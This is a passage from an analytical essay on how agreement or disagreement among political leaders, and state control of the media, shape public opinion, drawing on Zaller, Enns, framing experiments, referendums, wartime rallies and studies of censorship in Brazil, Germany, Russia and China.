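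Political leaders were also responding to what they thought voters would want. "We don't have a prayer of staying in Vietnam," President Kennedy told a friendly journalist in 1963. But he added that he couldn't give up the territory to the Communists and still expect Americans to reelect him. Johnson had similar fears, and an adviser warned him that his Republican opponent in 1964 would exploit any lack of firmness. Zaller's term "latent opinion" refers to what voters will think later, once a policy has had its effects and the opposition has attacked it.

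Polls can measure only the effects of messages that politicians send. If politicians mostly stay silent when they expect to fail, the cues that researchers observe are the ones most likely to work. Zaller accepts that studies of this kind, including his own, therefore tend to overstate how much leaders can move opinion. If Johnson had campaigned to accept defeat in Vietnam, he would presumably have won over some well-informed liberals, but he might have moved the rest of the public much less than the campaign for the war did.

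### Whether the number of messages matters or the proportion

Enns disputes the claim that less informed people changed their minds about Vietnam later than others. He argues that opinion follows the proportion of messages on each side rather than their number, which would mean that more and less informed people should change their minds at the same time.

People who receive more messages still get a more accurate impression of the news. In Enns's example of 20 liberal messages and 10 conservative ones, someone who receives three has about a 25 percent chance of getting mostly conservative ones, while someone who receives 27 will always get mostly liberal ones. These chance errors should roughly average out across a large group of inattentive people.

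The argument depends on inattentive people receiving at least some information. Enns thinks they do, because they can absorb an impression without remembering the facts. When American forces killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in 2006, many people didn't know who he was, but the headlines made it clear that his death was good news for the American side. The argument also doesn't require everyone to follow the same news. A source that is mostly positive about a war and one that is mostly negative will both become more negative in a month of heavy casualties.

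Enns and Zaller disagree partly about what it means for a message to be loud. Enns assumes that a given person is equally likely to receive a message from either side, so the person's awareness cancels out of the proportion of messages received from each side. In Zaller's equations, the louder message has a greater advantage among inattentive people. With the reception probabilities used above for Vietnam, the louder message makes up on average 83 percent of what the least aware receive, 64 percent for the middle group and 52 percent for the most aware. The opinions of these groups would therefore not move together, even if people responded only to proportions.

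Enns tested his view with a question that Gallup asked 41 times between 1965 and 1975, about whether people approved of the president's handling of Vietnam. He had to use education in place of political awareness. This seems acceptable, because in another series of surveys, on defense spending, the opinions of the least educated and the least informed had a correlation of 0.96 over time. On Vietnam, approval among people with only elementary schooling rose and fell with approval among the college-educated, with a correlation of 0.87, and showed no sign of lagging behind it.

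Enns then compared approval with the news in 1966 and 1967, when Gallup asked the question almost every month. He measured the news by the share of Vietnam events reported in the *New York Times* over the previous thirty days that would support the president's case. A typical change in this share (one standard deviation) was associated with a 3.8-point change in approval among people with only elementary schooling. His model accounted for 66 percent of the variation in approval changes among those who hadn't completed eighth grade, compared with 16 percent among people with some college education. These figures are rough because they are based on only 14 changes in approval.

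The difference between the groups is larger in the individual answers. Going from the least to the most favorable news raised the probability of approval by 0.17 among people with elementary schooling and by 0.33 among those with less than eight grades. Among people with some college education, the news had no detectable effect, even with more than 8,600 answers.

The least educated responded most. This doesn't fit very well with Zaller's model, in which the least informed react last, or with the idea of uniform change. Inertial resistance might explain it. People with more education had presumably accumulated more reasons for their view of the president, so a month of good or bad news made less difference to them. In the same analysis, a group's approval in the previous survey helped predict its current approval only among the college-educated.

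The result is also weak evidence about the crossover, because Gallup asked whether people approved of how Johnson was handling the war, while Zaller used a question about whether the United States should pull out, stay while trying to end the fighting, or take a stronger stand. A hawk who wanted more bombing and a dove who wanted withdrawal would answer Zaller's question differently, but both might disapprove of Johnson's handling of the war. Enns considers the two questions similar enough to compare, and he finds that approval among educated Democrats and Republicans moved together between 1965 and 1968, with a correlation of 0.84. But the two groups may have been growing unhappy with Johnson for opposite reasons.

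Defense spending is a better case for the proportional view, since the question asks directly whether the government spends too much or too little. Enns combined 46 surveys into a yearly series, and the correlations between the groups he compared were at least 0.89. People with elementary schooling responded about three quarters as strongly as college graduates to news about relations with the Soviet Union, and a little over half as strongly to changes in the defense budget. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 16 yearly observations, a real difference of that size would be easy to miss.

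Both sides could be partly right. News about a war or a budget comes out steadily for years, and even people who avoid politics hear whether things are going well. They are more likely to miss a new antiwar argument, made at first by a few senators and professors, until it is widely repeated.

### What happens when one side becomes much louder

The two views differ on what one side gains by sending more messages. The table below shows the probability of a favorable answer in three cases. In the first, a simplified version of Enns's view, only the proportion of new messages on each side matters. The second case adds the new messages to the man's four old reasons, and the third adds them to his neighbor's forty.

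| New messages accepted | Only new messages count | Stock of 2 for, 2 against | Stock of 20 for, 20 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for, 6 against | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 for, none against | 100% | 80% | 57% |
| 60 for, 6 against | 91% | 89% | 75% |
| 60 for, none against | 100% | 97% | 80% |

If only the proportion of messages matters, silencing the opponent changes opinion more than sending ten times as many messages, and once the opponent is silent, sending more has no further effect. For the neighbor with forty old reasons, sending more messages has the larger effect. Six unanswered messages barely change her opinion, while sixty messages against an active opponent bring her to 75 percent. On a familiar issue, then, a side might gain more by sending many more messages than by silencing its opponent and sending the same number as before. This holds only if she accepts the sixty messages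 and counts them as sixty separate reasons.

The gains also shrink as volume grows. In the first column, doubling one side's messages from 6 to 12 raises the probability from 50 to 67 percent, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 91 percent. Multiplying them by a hundred instead of ten would add only 8 more points. If both sides send ten times as many messages, the probability stays the same.

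In Zaller's equations, extra volume raises the chance that a person receives the message, so it stops helping once everyone has received it. In the earlier example, support started at 40 percent, and acceptance was 0.9 among the least aware, 0.6 in the middle group and 0.2 among the most aware. A message that reached everybody would raise support to 74 percent. Further repetition would not raise it any more, because the remaining people have already heard the message and rejected it.

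That limit could be too low if each repetition gives a person another chance to accept. Suppose a Republican accepts 90 percent of Republican messages and 10 percent of Democratic ones. Democrats would need to send nine times as many messages to have the same number accepted, which is difficult but not impossible. However, someone who has recognized a message as Democratic once will probably recognize it again, so repetition should work better on people who can't tell where the message comes from.

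The two views also differ on how much a weak opposition can achieve. If only proportions matter, a side that sends a tenth as many messages as its opponent has a tenth as much weight, among attentive and inattentive people alike. In Zaller's model, attentive people are likely to receive even an infrequent message, and it may give them the cue they need to reject the more frequent one. A small opposition could therefore help attentive people resist the dominant message while having almost no effect on the rest.

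### Experiments with competing frames

Framing experiments can isolate the effect of an opposing message because researchers decide who hears what, which they can't do in surveys of real debates. A frame presents an issue in a way that emphasizes some considerations over others. In an experiment by the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, 85 percent of people would let a hate group hold a rally when the question began with the importance of free speech, but only 45 percent would when it began with the risk of violence. The 40-point gap is the difference between two opposing frames, so each may have moved opinion by less than that on its own.

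When people received both frames together, most of the difference disappeared, and their answers depended more on their existing values. This looks like countervalent resistance, since each frame may have stopped the other from moving opinion.

In real campaigns, the sides also take turns. Chong and Druckman, in *Counter-Framing Effects*, point out that each side has to respond to its opponent's frames as well as promote its own, and that scholars had paid little attention to this process over time. Chong and Druckman's own earlier experiments, published in 2007, tested frames that competed simultaneously. Adults and students read frames about limiting urban growth or about a rally by an extremist group, then gave their opinions. Some read one frame, some read the same frame twice and others read frames from both sides. Chong and Druckman had tested the frames beforehand to see which arguments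 people found strong.

The strength of a frame mattered more than how often people read it. Strong frames on opposite sides tended to offset each other, but a weak frame did little against a strong one and could backfire. These results are hard to explain by the proportion of messages on each side alone, since two weak arguments should then beat one strong one. They also suggest that a side gains more from finding a better argument than from repeating the one it has.

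In experiments published in 2010, the same researchers separated the opposing frames by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the frame they had read last, because the effect of the first had faded. Frames that cancelled out when people read them together could therefore still leave a clear difference when read in sequence. People who thought about the issue more carefully, however, stayed closer to the first frame.

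*Counter-Framing Effects* extends this by varying when and how often people receive the opposing frame. The best way to answer a frame depends on the audience. People motivated to form strong opinions tend to defend the position they took in response to the first frame, at least under some conditions.

In the airport example, six messages for and six against gave 50 percent whichever side came first. The experiments suggest that order does matter, but in opposite directions for different people. People who form opinions casually recall later messages more easily, so a late opponent can undo much of what a one-sided campaign has achieved. When people form firm opinions early, the first side gains an advantage that a later opponent may struggle to remove, even with equally good arguments.

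These experiments probably exaggerate some effects and miss others. Everyone in them receives the message, while much of the public outside them would not. They also find the largest effects on weakly held attitudes, which tend to change back quickly. And if participants had already heard a frame many times, the experiment measures only the effect of hearing it once more, so a frame that shaped their opinions years earlier could appear to have no effect.

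## Opinion shifts when political leaders agreed

When political leaders who normally disagree take the same side, almost no prominent figure argues against them. Such periods are the closest thing outside experiments to removing an opposing message. Public opinion has sometimes shifted a lot during them, as the receive-accept-sample model predicts. But the leaders' agreement may not have caused these shifts. A recent event might have changed the public's mind anyway, or the leaders may have agreed because they could see where public opinion was heading.

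A large change in the polls is not enough to show that leaders caused it. The case is stronger if opinion changed after the leaders took their position, and if people who trust those leaders changed their views more than everyone else.

### Leaders who suddenly changed sides

Nixon's wage and price controls pass both tests fairly well, because support jumped right after his 1971 speech and rose most among Republican activists. Inflation had worried Americans for some time, so it doesn't explain why Republicans changed their minds that week.

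Nixon's speech also froze wages and prices at once, and some people may have approved simply because a president was finally doing something. A year earlier, the Democratic Congress had given him the power to impose controls. The messages became one-sided because Nixon, the policy's most important opponent, gave in. This makes the case a poor guide to what leaders could achieve by agreeing on a policy the public disliked.

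Denmark provides a better test. Political parties rarely change position on a major issue, so researchers seldom get to see how their voters respond. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, interviewed the same people in five waves around two such reversals. The issues, described in Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow*, were how long people could draw unemployment benefits and whether to keep an early retirement scheme. The governing Liberal Party had promised to leave both alone, but in 2010 it backed shortening the benefit period, and in early 2011 it backed abolishing the retirement scheme.

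Liberal voters moved immediately and substantially toward their party's new support for the cuts, even when it contradicted what they had told interviewers earlier. Few of these voters can have joined the party because they wanted the cuts, since the party had opposed them until then.

A worsening economy might have persuaded people that the cuts were necessary, but it should have persuaded other parties' voters too. Suppose support for a cut rises 15 points among Liberal voters and 5 points among everyone else. The 10-point difference is an estimate of the party's own effect. That estimate is too high if other parties' attacks on the cut were turning their voters against it. If those voters had instead become 5 points less favorable, the difference would be 20 points, even though Liberal voters had moved only 15.

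In Denmark, the information flow was two-sided. In *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders*, Slothuus and Petersen used a six-wave panel to study the center-right parties' reversals of 2010–11 and found that opinion polarized along party lines. The shifts were about as large as those in experiments in which people are told where their party stands. The Danish evidence shows that a party can change its own voters' opinions, but it only suggests what would happen if every party changed position together.

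### Britain's vote on Europe in 1975

Britain joined the European Community in 1973. Two years later, Harold Wilson's Labour government renegotiated the terms and held a referendum on whether to stay. Wilson, the new Conservative leader Margaret Thatcher and the Liberals all recommended a Yes vote, as did almost every national newspaper. The Yes campaign spent about £1.5 million. The No campaign spent about £130,000, nearly all of it from the £125,000 grant that the government gave each side. Every household also got three official pamphlets, two of which argued for staying.

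Even so, the flow of information was lopsided rather than one-sided, and voters could easily hear the case against membership. Seven cabinet ministers campaigned for No, more Labour members of parliament voted against the new terms than for them, and a special Labour conference rejected membership by about two to one. Broadcasters gave the campaigns equal time.

At the start of 1975, British polls found more people wanting to leave the European Community than to stay. On June 5, 67 percent voted to stay. Most of the change had happened by the end of March, about when Wilson finished the renegotiation and the cabinet recommended staying, and well before the main campaign. The Yes side's lead then stayed roughly the same until the vote. The Yes campaign's later spending and newspaper support may have helped maintain this lead, but they can't explain the earlier shift.

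Wilson's recommendation fits the timing much better. Before the renegotiation, Gallup had asked people how they would vote if the government won new terms and advised them to stay. Most said they would vote to stay, although more people wanted to leave when the question didn't mention advice. Conservative voters, whose leaders were nearly united, also backed membership more heavily than Labour voters, whose leaders were divided.

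But a voter who had objected to Britain's budget contribution could also have changed sides after reading about the concessions in the new terms, regardless of Wilson's advice. Gallup's question combined the new terms with the government's advice, so the responses can't separate their effects. The responses also show that, before he made any recommendation, Wilson had good reason to expect voters to follow him.

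### Canada in the first months of COVID-19

Messages from Canadian politicians came closer to a true one-sided flow in the spring of 2020. The political scientist Eric Merkley and colleagues examined social media posts by members of parliament and found no member of any party who played down the pandemic. People in conservative areas searched Google for information about the virus about as much as people elsewhere did. In a survey of about 2,500 people, supporters of different parties differed little in how seriously they took the virus or how much they kept their distance from others. In the United States, where President Trump at first minimized the danger and Democrats did not, supporters of the two parties already differed widely.

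This is good evidence that people don't polarize when their leaders give them no cue to, but weaker evidence that leaders moved opinion. There is no comparable measurement from before the pandemic, when nobody had a view on social distancing. Canadians were also watching hospitals fill up in Italy and New York, which could have persuaded politicians and the public separately. The study had no comparison group of Canadians who saw the same news but heard a divided parliament.

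The comparison with the United States partly fills this gap, because Americans saw much the same news. But American partisans already disliked and distrusted each other more, and Trump's opponents might have doubted him even if the Democrats had praised him. A later war provides some evidence for this.

### Wartime rallies with and without dissent

In the days after September 11, 2001, almost no prominent American politician criticized the president. George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51 percent on September 10 to 86 percent five days later and 90 percent on September 22 (Hetherington and Nelson 2003, *Anatomy of a Rally Effect*). This is the largest rally effect on record, a rally effect being a sudden and substantial rise in approval of the president after a dramatic international event. Among Democrats, approval rose from 28 percent a month before the attacks to 84 percent on September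 21. Among Republicans, it was already 89 percent and rose to 98 percent.

One of the two main explanations for rallies is that people support the president in a crisis out of patriotism, because he stands for the country. The political scientist Richard Brody objected that this has too many exceptions. Americans rallied to Gerald Ford in 1975 over the seizure of an American ship, the *Mayaguez*, but not to Lyndon Johnson in 1968 over the seizure of another, the *Pueblo*. Brody's own explanation was that opposition leaders made the difference. If they hold back, journalists have no criticism to report, and the public concludes that the president must be doing his job well.

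Hetherington and Nelson reply that people had reason enough to react differently, because Ford sent marines to rescue the *Mayaguez* whereas Johnson left the *Pueblo* in captivity. They also suspect that Brody has reversed cause and effect. Opposition leaders usually keep quiet because they believe the public already supports the president. In 1979, the Republican candidate John Connally criticized President Carter the day after Iranians seized the American hostages. The public reacted with such hostility that he reversed himself and called for everyone to rally behind Carter. Democratic leaders in Congress who attacked Ronald Reagan's invasion of Grenada backed down in much the same way.

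They accept that a rally lasts longer when opposition leaders stay silent. During 2002, Democratic leaders criticized Bush over the economy and corporate scandals but mostly supported him on terrorism. His approval among Democrats fell to 45 percent by early October, 39 points below its peak but still 17 points above its level before the September 11 attacks. In a January 2002 ABC News poll, 69 percent said they trusted the government most or all of the time when the question mentioned national security and terrorism, compared with 38 percent when it mentioned the economy, health care and education. Democrats who criticized Bush on domestic matters may have lowered his approval partly by reminding people of those matters, without changing anyone's view of the war.

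Leaders' silence may also have led members of the public to keep their objections to themselves. In *The Media and the Gulf War*, Allen, O'Loughlin and colleagues attribute the high and lasting support for the 1991 war partly to a "spiral of silence", in which people who believe they are in the minority stop saying what they think, so others hear even less disagreement. Some people who seemed to have been persuaded could therefore have been reluctant to contradict an interviewer.

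Wars can start with strong public support even when the opposition party resists them. Most Democrats in Congress voted against the 1991 war just before it began. George H. W. Bush's approval jumped 18 points when the fighting started, and it eventually rose from 61 percent to nearly the 90 percent his son would later reach. In October 2002, 61 percent of House Democrats voted against authorizing the invasion of Iraq. Hogenboom-Jones's *Approval of Iran War in Historical Context* reports that Gallup found 76 percent approval when the war began the following spring. Approval had fallen to 60 percent nine months later.

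The 2026 war in Iran did not begin this way. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28 and killed Iran's supreme leader. Ramsay and Gallagher (2026) review the polls in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* and find that the administration's best early result was an even split. In a CNN poll that ended on March 1, 41 percent approved of the decision to attack. Support drifted down into the 30s after the first week, and President Trump's overall approval slipped from 41 percent just before the war to 39 percent in early April. By June, Gallup found that 34 percent of Americans approved of the military action, including 79 percent of Republicans, 26 percent of independents and 8 percent of Democrats.

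Democratic dissent does not easily explain the war's early unpopularity. Two days into the war, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Americans Are Skeptical About Operation Epic Fury* (2026) predicted that Congress would divide largely along party lines over requiring Trump to seek its authorization, but the polls were negative almost immediately, before the public could have heard much of a debate. Ramsay and Gallagher also describe the Democrats' message as narrow. Party leaders mostly demanded that Congress have a say, which was popular, and avoided saying what they would do about Iran instead. In late April, voters trusted Democrats on Iran no more than they trusted Republicans.

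Ordinary Democrats probably didn't need cues from their leaders to form an opinion of the war, because they knew Trump had started it. Quinnipiac found that 42 percent of registered voters approved of his performance as commander in chief and 38 percent approved of his handling of Iran, so some people who approved of him in that role did not approve of how he handled Iran. Party cues are less helpful in explaining the views of independents, 66 percent of whom opposed the war by the second half of April.

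The war's supporters had also done little to prepare the public for it. The Bush administration made its case for months before invading Iraq. The 2026 attack on Iran came as a surprise, and a week later 62 percent of registered voters said the Trump administration hadn't clearly explained its reasons. A majority said Iran had not been an imminent military threat. The lack of a rally might therefore reflect a weak message in favor of the war more than a strong one against it.

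Results also affect opinion, and airstrikes are much easier to approve of once they have ended without a long war. In June 2025, a few days before the US struck Iran's nuclear sites, 16 percent of respondents supported US involvement in the fighting between Israel and Iran. That fall, 60 percent approved of the strikes, according to RealClearPolling's *Iran War Currently Unpopular But Approval Hinges on Results*. The two polls asked different questions, so the change in opinion was surely smaller than 44 points.

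Comparing wars in this way assumes that the public hears everything politicians say. In *Crossing the Water's Edge*, Baum and Groeling (2008) argue that news coverage of a debate often differs from the debate itself and may matter more. They collected every evaluation of the president by a member of Congress that appeared on the three network evening newscasts in the weeks around each major American use of force between 1979 and 2003. They report strong support for their theory, in which a message's effect also depends on how credible it is coming from that speaker. For instance, criticism from the president's own party is harder to dismiss than criticism from his opponents. A president could lose a rally in public support if journalists kept interviewing the few dissenters in an otherwise nearly silent party.

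Rallies are mixed evidence about the effect of one-sided information flows on opinion. The largest rally came when dissent was lowest, but it also followed the deadliest attack. Large rallies in 1991 and 2003 followed open disagreement in Congress, and in 2026 public opinion was against the president before the opposition had said much.

### Agreements that voters rejected

In August 1992, Canadian leaders agreed on the Charlottetown Accord, which would have changed the constitution to recognize Quebec as a distinct society, reform the Senate and establish Indigenous self-government. Support among leaders was unusually broad and included the prime minister, the leaders of the two main opposition parties, all ten provincial premiers and national Indigenous leaders. About 55 percent of voters rejected the accord in a referendum on October 26, although the Yes side had outspent the No side many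 times over and led comfortably in early polls.

The opponents included Quebec's separatist parties and the Reform Party, then a small party based in western Canada. The most important was probably Pierre Trudeau, a former prime minister, who attacked the accord in a speech on October 1. Researchers interviewing new people every day found that support outside Quebec dropped sharply around then. This resembles what Zaller's model predicts when a trusted dissenter gives attentive people a reason to resist. But Trudeau can't account for the whole result, because the No side also won in Quebec, where many voters thought the accord gave the province too little, while many in the west thought it gave Quebec too much.

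On March 8, 2024, Irish voters rejected two constitutional changes that the government had proposed. One would have extended the constitution's definition of the family to include "durable relationships" other than marriage. The other would have replaced an article about women's duties in the home with one that recognized care within families. Every large party supported both changes, including Sinn Féin, the main opposition party. Polls some weeks earlier showed both ahead, but many people were undecided. In the referendums, 68 percent voted against the first and 74 percent against the second.

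Their opponents were Aontú, a small party, along with some independent politicians and a few lawyers, including a former justice minister. They argued that nobody knew which relationships counted as durable, and disability campaigners complained that the care amendment promised too little. Irish broadcasters also have to treat both sides of a referendum fairly, whatever the balance in parliament. So the messages voters heard were much closer to two-sided than one would expect from the parties' positions.

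The No campaigners in Britain in 1975 also had airtime and well-known speakers, but they lost by two to one. One reason may be that Tony Benn, on the left of Labour, and Enoch Powell, a former Conservative on the nationalist right, alarmed many moderate voters, whereas Trudeau still had a large following among the people he needed to persuade. Another reason is that a Yes vote in 1975 kept things as they were. In Canada and Ireland, a Yes vote meant changing the constitution. Voters who were confused or distrusted politicians could reject the proposal and keep what they had, so opponents needed only to create doubt.

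This second explanation seems to account for more of the difference, since nobody with Trudeau's standing led the No side in Ireland, but there are too few cases to tell how much each contributed. People also have to act on their opinions in a referendum. A voter who has absorbed a favorable message from every party may tell a pollster Yes in February, then think about it properly for the first time and vote No in March.

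### Publics that did not follow

Hochschild (2012), in *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?*, makes a more general case that agreement among elites is not enough. The article sorts American examples by whether citizens followed reasonably unified elites and whether they were right to. This gives four groups, with these examples:

| | Citizens should have followed | Citizens should not have followed |
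|---|---|---|
| They followed | Civil rights laws, warnings about smoking | Racial science, Vietnam, the invasion of Iraq |
| They did not follow | Global warming, evolution | The attempt to remove Bill Clinton, the origin of the Tea Party |

Hochschild's judgment of whether people should have followed their leaders depends on her values and on later events, as she acknowledges for Vietnam, Iraq and the Tea Party. The table's rows are more relevant here because they concern how strongly elite agreement influences opinion.

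The most impressive success was the slow shift in opinion and behavior on smoking. Between 1960 and 1990, the share of Americans who linked smoking to cancer rose from about half to nearly everyone. Cigarette consumption fell from 4,345 per adult in 1963 to just under 1,700 in 2006, and heavy smoking declined most steeply among the most educated. The government repeatedly issued reports throughout this time, so repetition over decades may have effects that researchers can't detect by studying a single campaign. But the tobacco companies argued back for much of the period, and higher taxes and smoking bans would have reduced consumption even if they persuaded nobody.

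In other cases, public opinion failed to follow scientific agreement for just as long. Scientists have agreed on evolution for generations, but since 1982 nearly half of Americans have consistently told Gallup that God created humans in roughly their present form within the last 10,000 years. Even among people with postgraduate degrees, about a quarter said so. The share of Americans who thought the effects of global warming had already begun rose from 48 percent in 1998 to 61 percent in 2008, then fell to 49 percent in 2011 while the scientific evidence grew stronger.

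Scientists are not the only elites, so these examples damage Zaller's argument less than they seem to. Preachers who teach creation and Republican politicians who doubted climate science are also elites, so the information flow on both subjects was two-sided, however united the experts were. Hochschild allows that citizens may fail to follow elites because elite opinion is too divided.

The Clinton case is harder to judge. After news of his affair with Monica Lewinsky broke in January 1998, commentators predicted that he would have to resign, and for months 63 percent of the evaluations of him on network news were negative. Yet at least three fifths of Americans approved of his job performance throughout, and fewer than half wanted him out of office in each of 25 polls that asked what should happen if he had lied under oath or obstructed justice. His ratings rose in the first ten days, when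 coverage was most hostile. Zaller himself took this as a sign that voters can stay focused on peace and prosperity while journalists are preoccupied with something else.

Democratic politicians did defend Clinton, so his supporters had some cues to follow. But the defense was quieter than the accusations at first, and from a simple count of messages one would have expected his ratings to fall. Messages can persuade people of a fact without changing the opinion it was supposed to change. People seem to have believed much of what they heard about the affair but still denied that it had anything to do with whether he was a good president.

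Agreement can be fragile when it depends on a claim that people can eventually check, as it did with Iraq. Before the invasion, between two thirds and nine tenths of Americans believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and support for the war rose after Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the evidence to the United Nations in February 2003. By November, no weapons had been found, and more than half of Americans thought that Bush had lied or hidden important information.

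### Leaders who guess what the public will accept

Zaller conceded in 2012 that his book had said too little about opinions that leaders can't easily shape, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes, which politicians have often chosen not to challenge even when they would have liked to. He calls leaders' cues endogenous, meaning that they depend partly on what leaders expect the public to want, as Kennedy's and Johnson's cues on Vietnam did.

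Democrats faced a similar choice in the fall of 2002, when Bush asked Congress to authorize an invasion of Iraq. Public opinion seemed to allow them to refuse. In September, Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans favored invading if other countries took part, but only 38 percent if the United States had to invade alone. Several leading Democratic senators, including John Kerry and Joe Biden, at first resisted giving Bush authority to act without the United Nations. A party strategist then told the *Washington Post* that every House Democrat in a tough race planned to vote with the president, and Kerry and Biden also dropped their resistance.

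Zaller argues that the leaders did not believe the polls. They worried about latent opinion, because they expected Republicans to accuse anyone who voted No of weakness toward Saddam Hussein and expected voters to agree once that attack began. Their votes then became cues that helped increase support for the war. If he is right, the leaders were responding to the public before they influenced it, and anyone relying only on a poll taken at the end would attribute all of the influence to the leaders.

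American views on defending Saudi Arabia suggest how badly a poll can miss latent opinion. In 1988, only 18 percent of Americans said they would send troops if Iran attacked the country. Within two years Iraq had invaded neighboring Kuwait, and more than 75 percent favored sending troops to Saudi Arabia. Leaders in Washington argued for it, but their arguments do not account for the whole increase, because people polled in 1988 could not imagine what the crisis would feel like.

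Studies can greatly overestimate party leaders' influence on public opinion if leaders promote only the policies on which they expect to succeed. Suppose leaders could agree to promote any of ten policies. Their joint support would raise public approval by 20 points on five of them and by only 2 points on the other five, an average of 11. If leaders can tell the two groups apart and promote only the first five, anyone who studies the campaigns that took place will conclude that the average effect is 20 points.

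Zaller still thinks that cues from Johnson's speeches and a nearly unanimous Congress won support for the Vietnam War from people who would otherwise not have given it. But he argues that leaders could not have won the same support for just any policy. One weakness of this argument is that nobody can observe latent opinion directly. Zaller infers it from history and from what politicians feared, and politicians can misjudge voters. The Democrats of 2002, for example, may have given in for fear of a political attack that would have failed.

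In the Canadian referendum of 1992 and the Irish referendums of 2024, political leaders agreed on proposals and evidently expected the public to support them, but voters rejected them. These cases are useful because they are less affected by leaders' tendency to put forward only proposals they expect to win. Had the leaders predicted the results correctly, they would probably have dropped the proposals, and researchers would have counted two fewer failures.

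## One-sided messages through control of the media

A government that controls the media can block its rivals' messages without having to win the rivals over. It also has less need than a democratic leader to back only policies that voters already seem ready to accept. Media control is therefore useful for testing whether messages change opinion, especially where some people happened to live out of range of a broadcast that others could receive.

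Censorship doesn't have the same effect as agreement, though. When Nixon adopted price controls, attentive Democrats and Republicans both heard people they trusted recommend the policy. People living under censorship usually know who runs the news and that the government has opponents, even if those opponents are in prison or abroad. Knowing this can be enough of a cue to reject a message. Daily life also gives people considerations that censors can't remove. Someone who hears every evening that the economy is booming but can't pay the heating bill has a reason to doubt the government, even without hearing from the opposition.

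Suppose a government sends four messages for every one from the opposition. If people accept both sides' messages at the same rate, 80 percent of their new considerations will favor the government. If they distrust official news, and accept a fifth of the government's messages but four fifths of the opposition's, each side will supply half, so distrust will cancel the government's advantage in volume. But if the opposition sends nothing, every new consideration from the media will favor the government, however few of its messages people accept. Only older considerations and personal experience can count against the government.

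### Support for Brazil's military government

Brazil's armed forces took power in 1964 and censored the press. In *Sources of Popular Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (1989), Barbara Geddes and John Zaller used a survey from 1972 and 1973 to see how support for the government varied with political awareness. Support was highest among people in the broad middle range of awareness. Geddes and Zaller argued that these people followed the news closely enough to receive the government's messages but didn't know enough to resist them.

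If leaders of every camp had backed the government freely, support should have kept rising with political awareness. Brazil's censors seem to have silenced critics without making the government's messages look like a consensus, at least to the people who followed politics most closely.

The economy was growing very fast, which gave Brazilians a reason to approve of the government regardless of what they heard on the news. Growth doesn't easily explain why the most aware were less supportive, since they were generally better educated and had probably gained more from it. But in Diermeier and Schnabel's theory, this kind of hump can also appear simply because attentive people have firmer opinions. Some of the government's critics may also have hidden their views from interviewers. The survey can't show how much support the government would have had with a free press.

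### When control of the signal changed

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to answering that question, because control of German radio passed from one side to the other within a few years. Between 1930 and early 1933, political news on the radio had an anti-Nazi slant. Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, and the Nazis took over the broadcasts before Germany voted again on March 5.

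Radio reception varied from place to place for reasons that had little to do with politics, such as terrain and distance to a transmitter. Adena and colleagues treat this variation as close to random and compare Nazi votes in places with better and worse reception. They find that radio reduced the Nazi vote while the news was against the Nazis, and that five weeks of Nazi broadcasts after the takeover were enough to reverse this effect.

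The finding is about the difference between places, not the national result. If the Nazi vote in a town with good reception had been 3 points lower than in a similar town without it, that gap would have disappeared five weeks later. The national Nazi vote rose by about 11 points between November 1932 and March 1933, to 44 percent, but much else had changed by then. The Reichstag had burned, the police were arresting Communists, and Nazi paramilitaries were attacking opponents. Comparing towns removes the influence of events that affected the whole country equally, but the comparison can't show that radio caused the whole national rise.

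The effect also depended on the audience. Once the Nazis had consolidated power, their broadcasts encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* reports that the propaganda worked best in places where antisemitism had historically been high, and backfired where it had been low. Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas (2018) found a similar pattern with Russian television in Ukraine, which won votes for pro-Russian parties mainly among people who already leaned that way and may have driven away some with strong pro-Western views.

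The receive-accept-sample model explains only part of this result. It predicts that people whose values conflict with a message will reject it and keep their opinion, but not that they will move in the opposite direction. Perhaps hateful broadcasts reminded unsympathetic listeners of their own reasons for disagreeing, or showed them what the government was really like.

*Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), by Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, studied the effect of the television channel NTV on Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999. NTV was then the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. Where people could watch NTV, the government's party, Unity, did 8.9 percentage points worse than in otherwise similar places. The main opposition parties together did 6.3 points better,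 and turnout was 3.8 points lower. NTV viewers were also more likely to vote for the opposition than other people who had reported the same voting intentions a month earlier.

Unity won about 23 percent of the vote. If the 8.9-point effect applied everywhere, it would have won around 30 percent in a Russia without NTV. That is a large effect for one channel, especially compared with the small effects researchers usually find in American campaigns. But Unity was only about three months old, so few voters can have had many reasons to support or oppose it beyond what they had just seen on television. This left them little basis for resisting new messages. NTV was also not neutral, since its owner favored one of Unity's rivals. The study therefore measures the effect of an opposing message on an audience that otherwise hears mostly the government's, rather than the effect of balanced news.

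### Students who could get past the censor

People may not look for opposing messages even when they can. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half of those offered access never used it, and those who did spent almost no time reading foreign news that China blocks.

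Some students also received temporary encouragement, including quizzes with small payments for answers they could find in the blocked news. These students started reading it and kept reading it after the payments stopped. They became better informed about events that the government censors, more pessimistic about the Chinese economy and less trusting of the government. They passed on a little of what they learned to their roommates.

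Chen and Yang conclude that the censorship could survive even if many people gained a way around it. The students hadn't known that foreign news was worth reading. They hadn't weighed it up and rejected it, so the problem was one of reception rather than acceptance. The study may understate demand for foreign news in a crisis, when people have a pressing reason to look for other sources. Students at Beijing universities are also unusual, and the study measured their political intentions more than their actions.

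Access to foreign media can even help a government. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared East Germans who could receive West German television with people around Dresden, who mostly could not. Those with access were more satisfied with life in East Germany, apparently because they watched West German television largely for entertainment. Access to foreign media therefore does not necessarily expose people to opposing messages.

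### How much of Hungary's media favored the government

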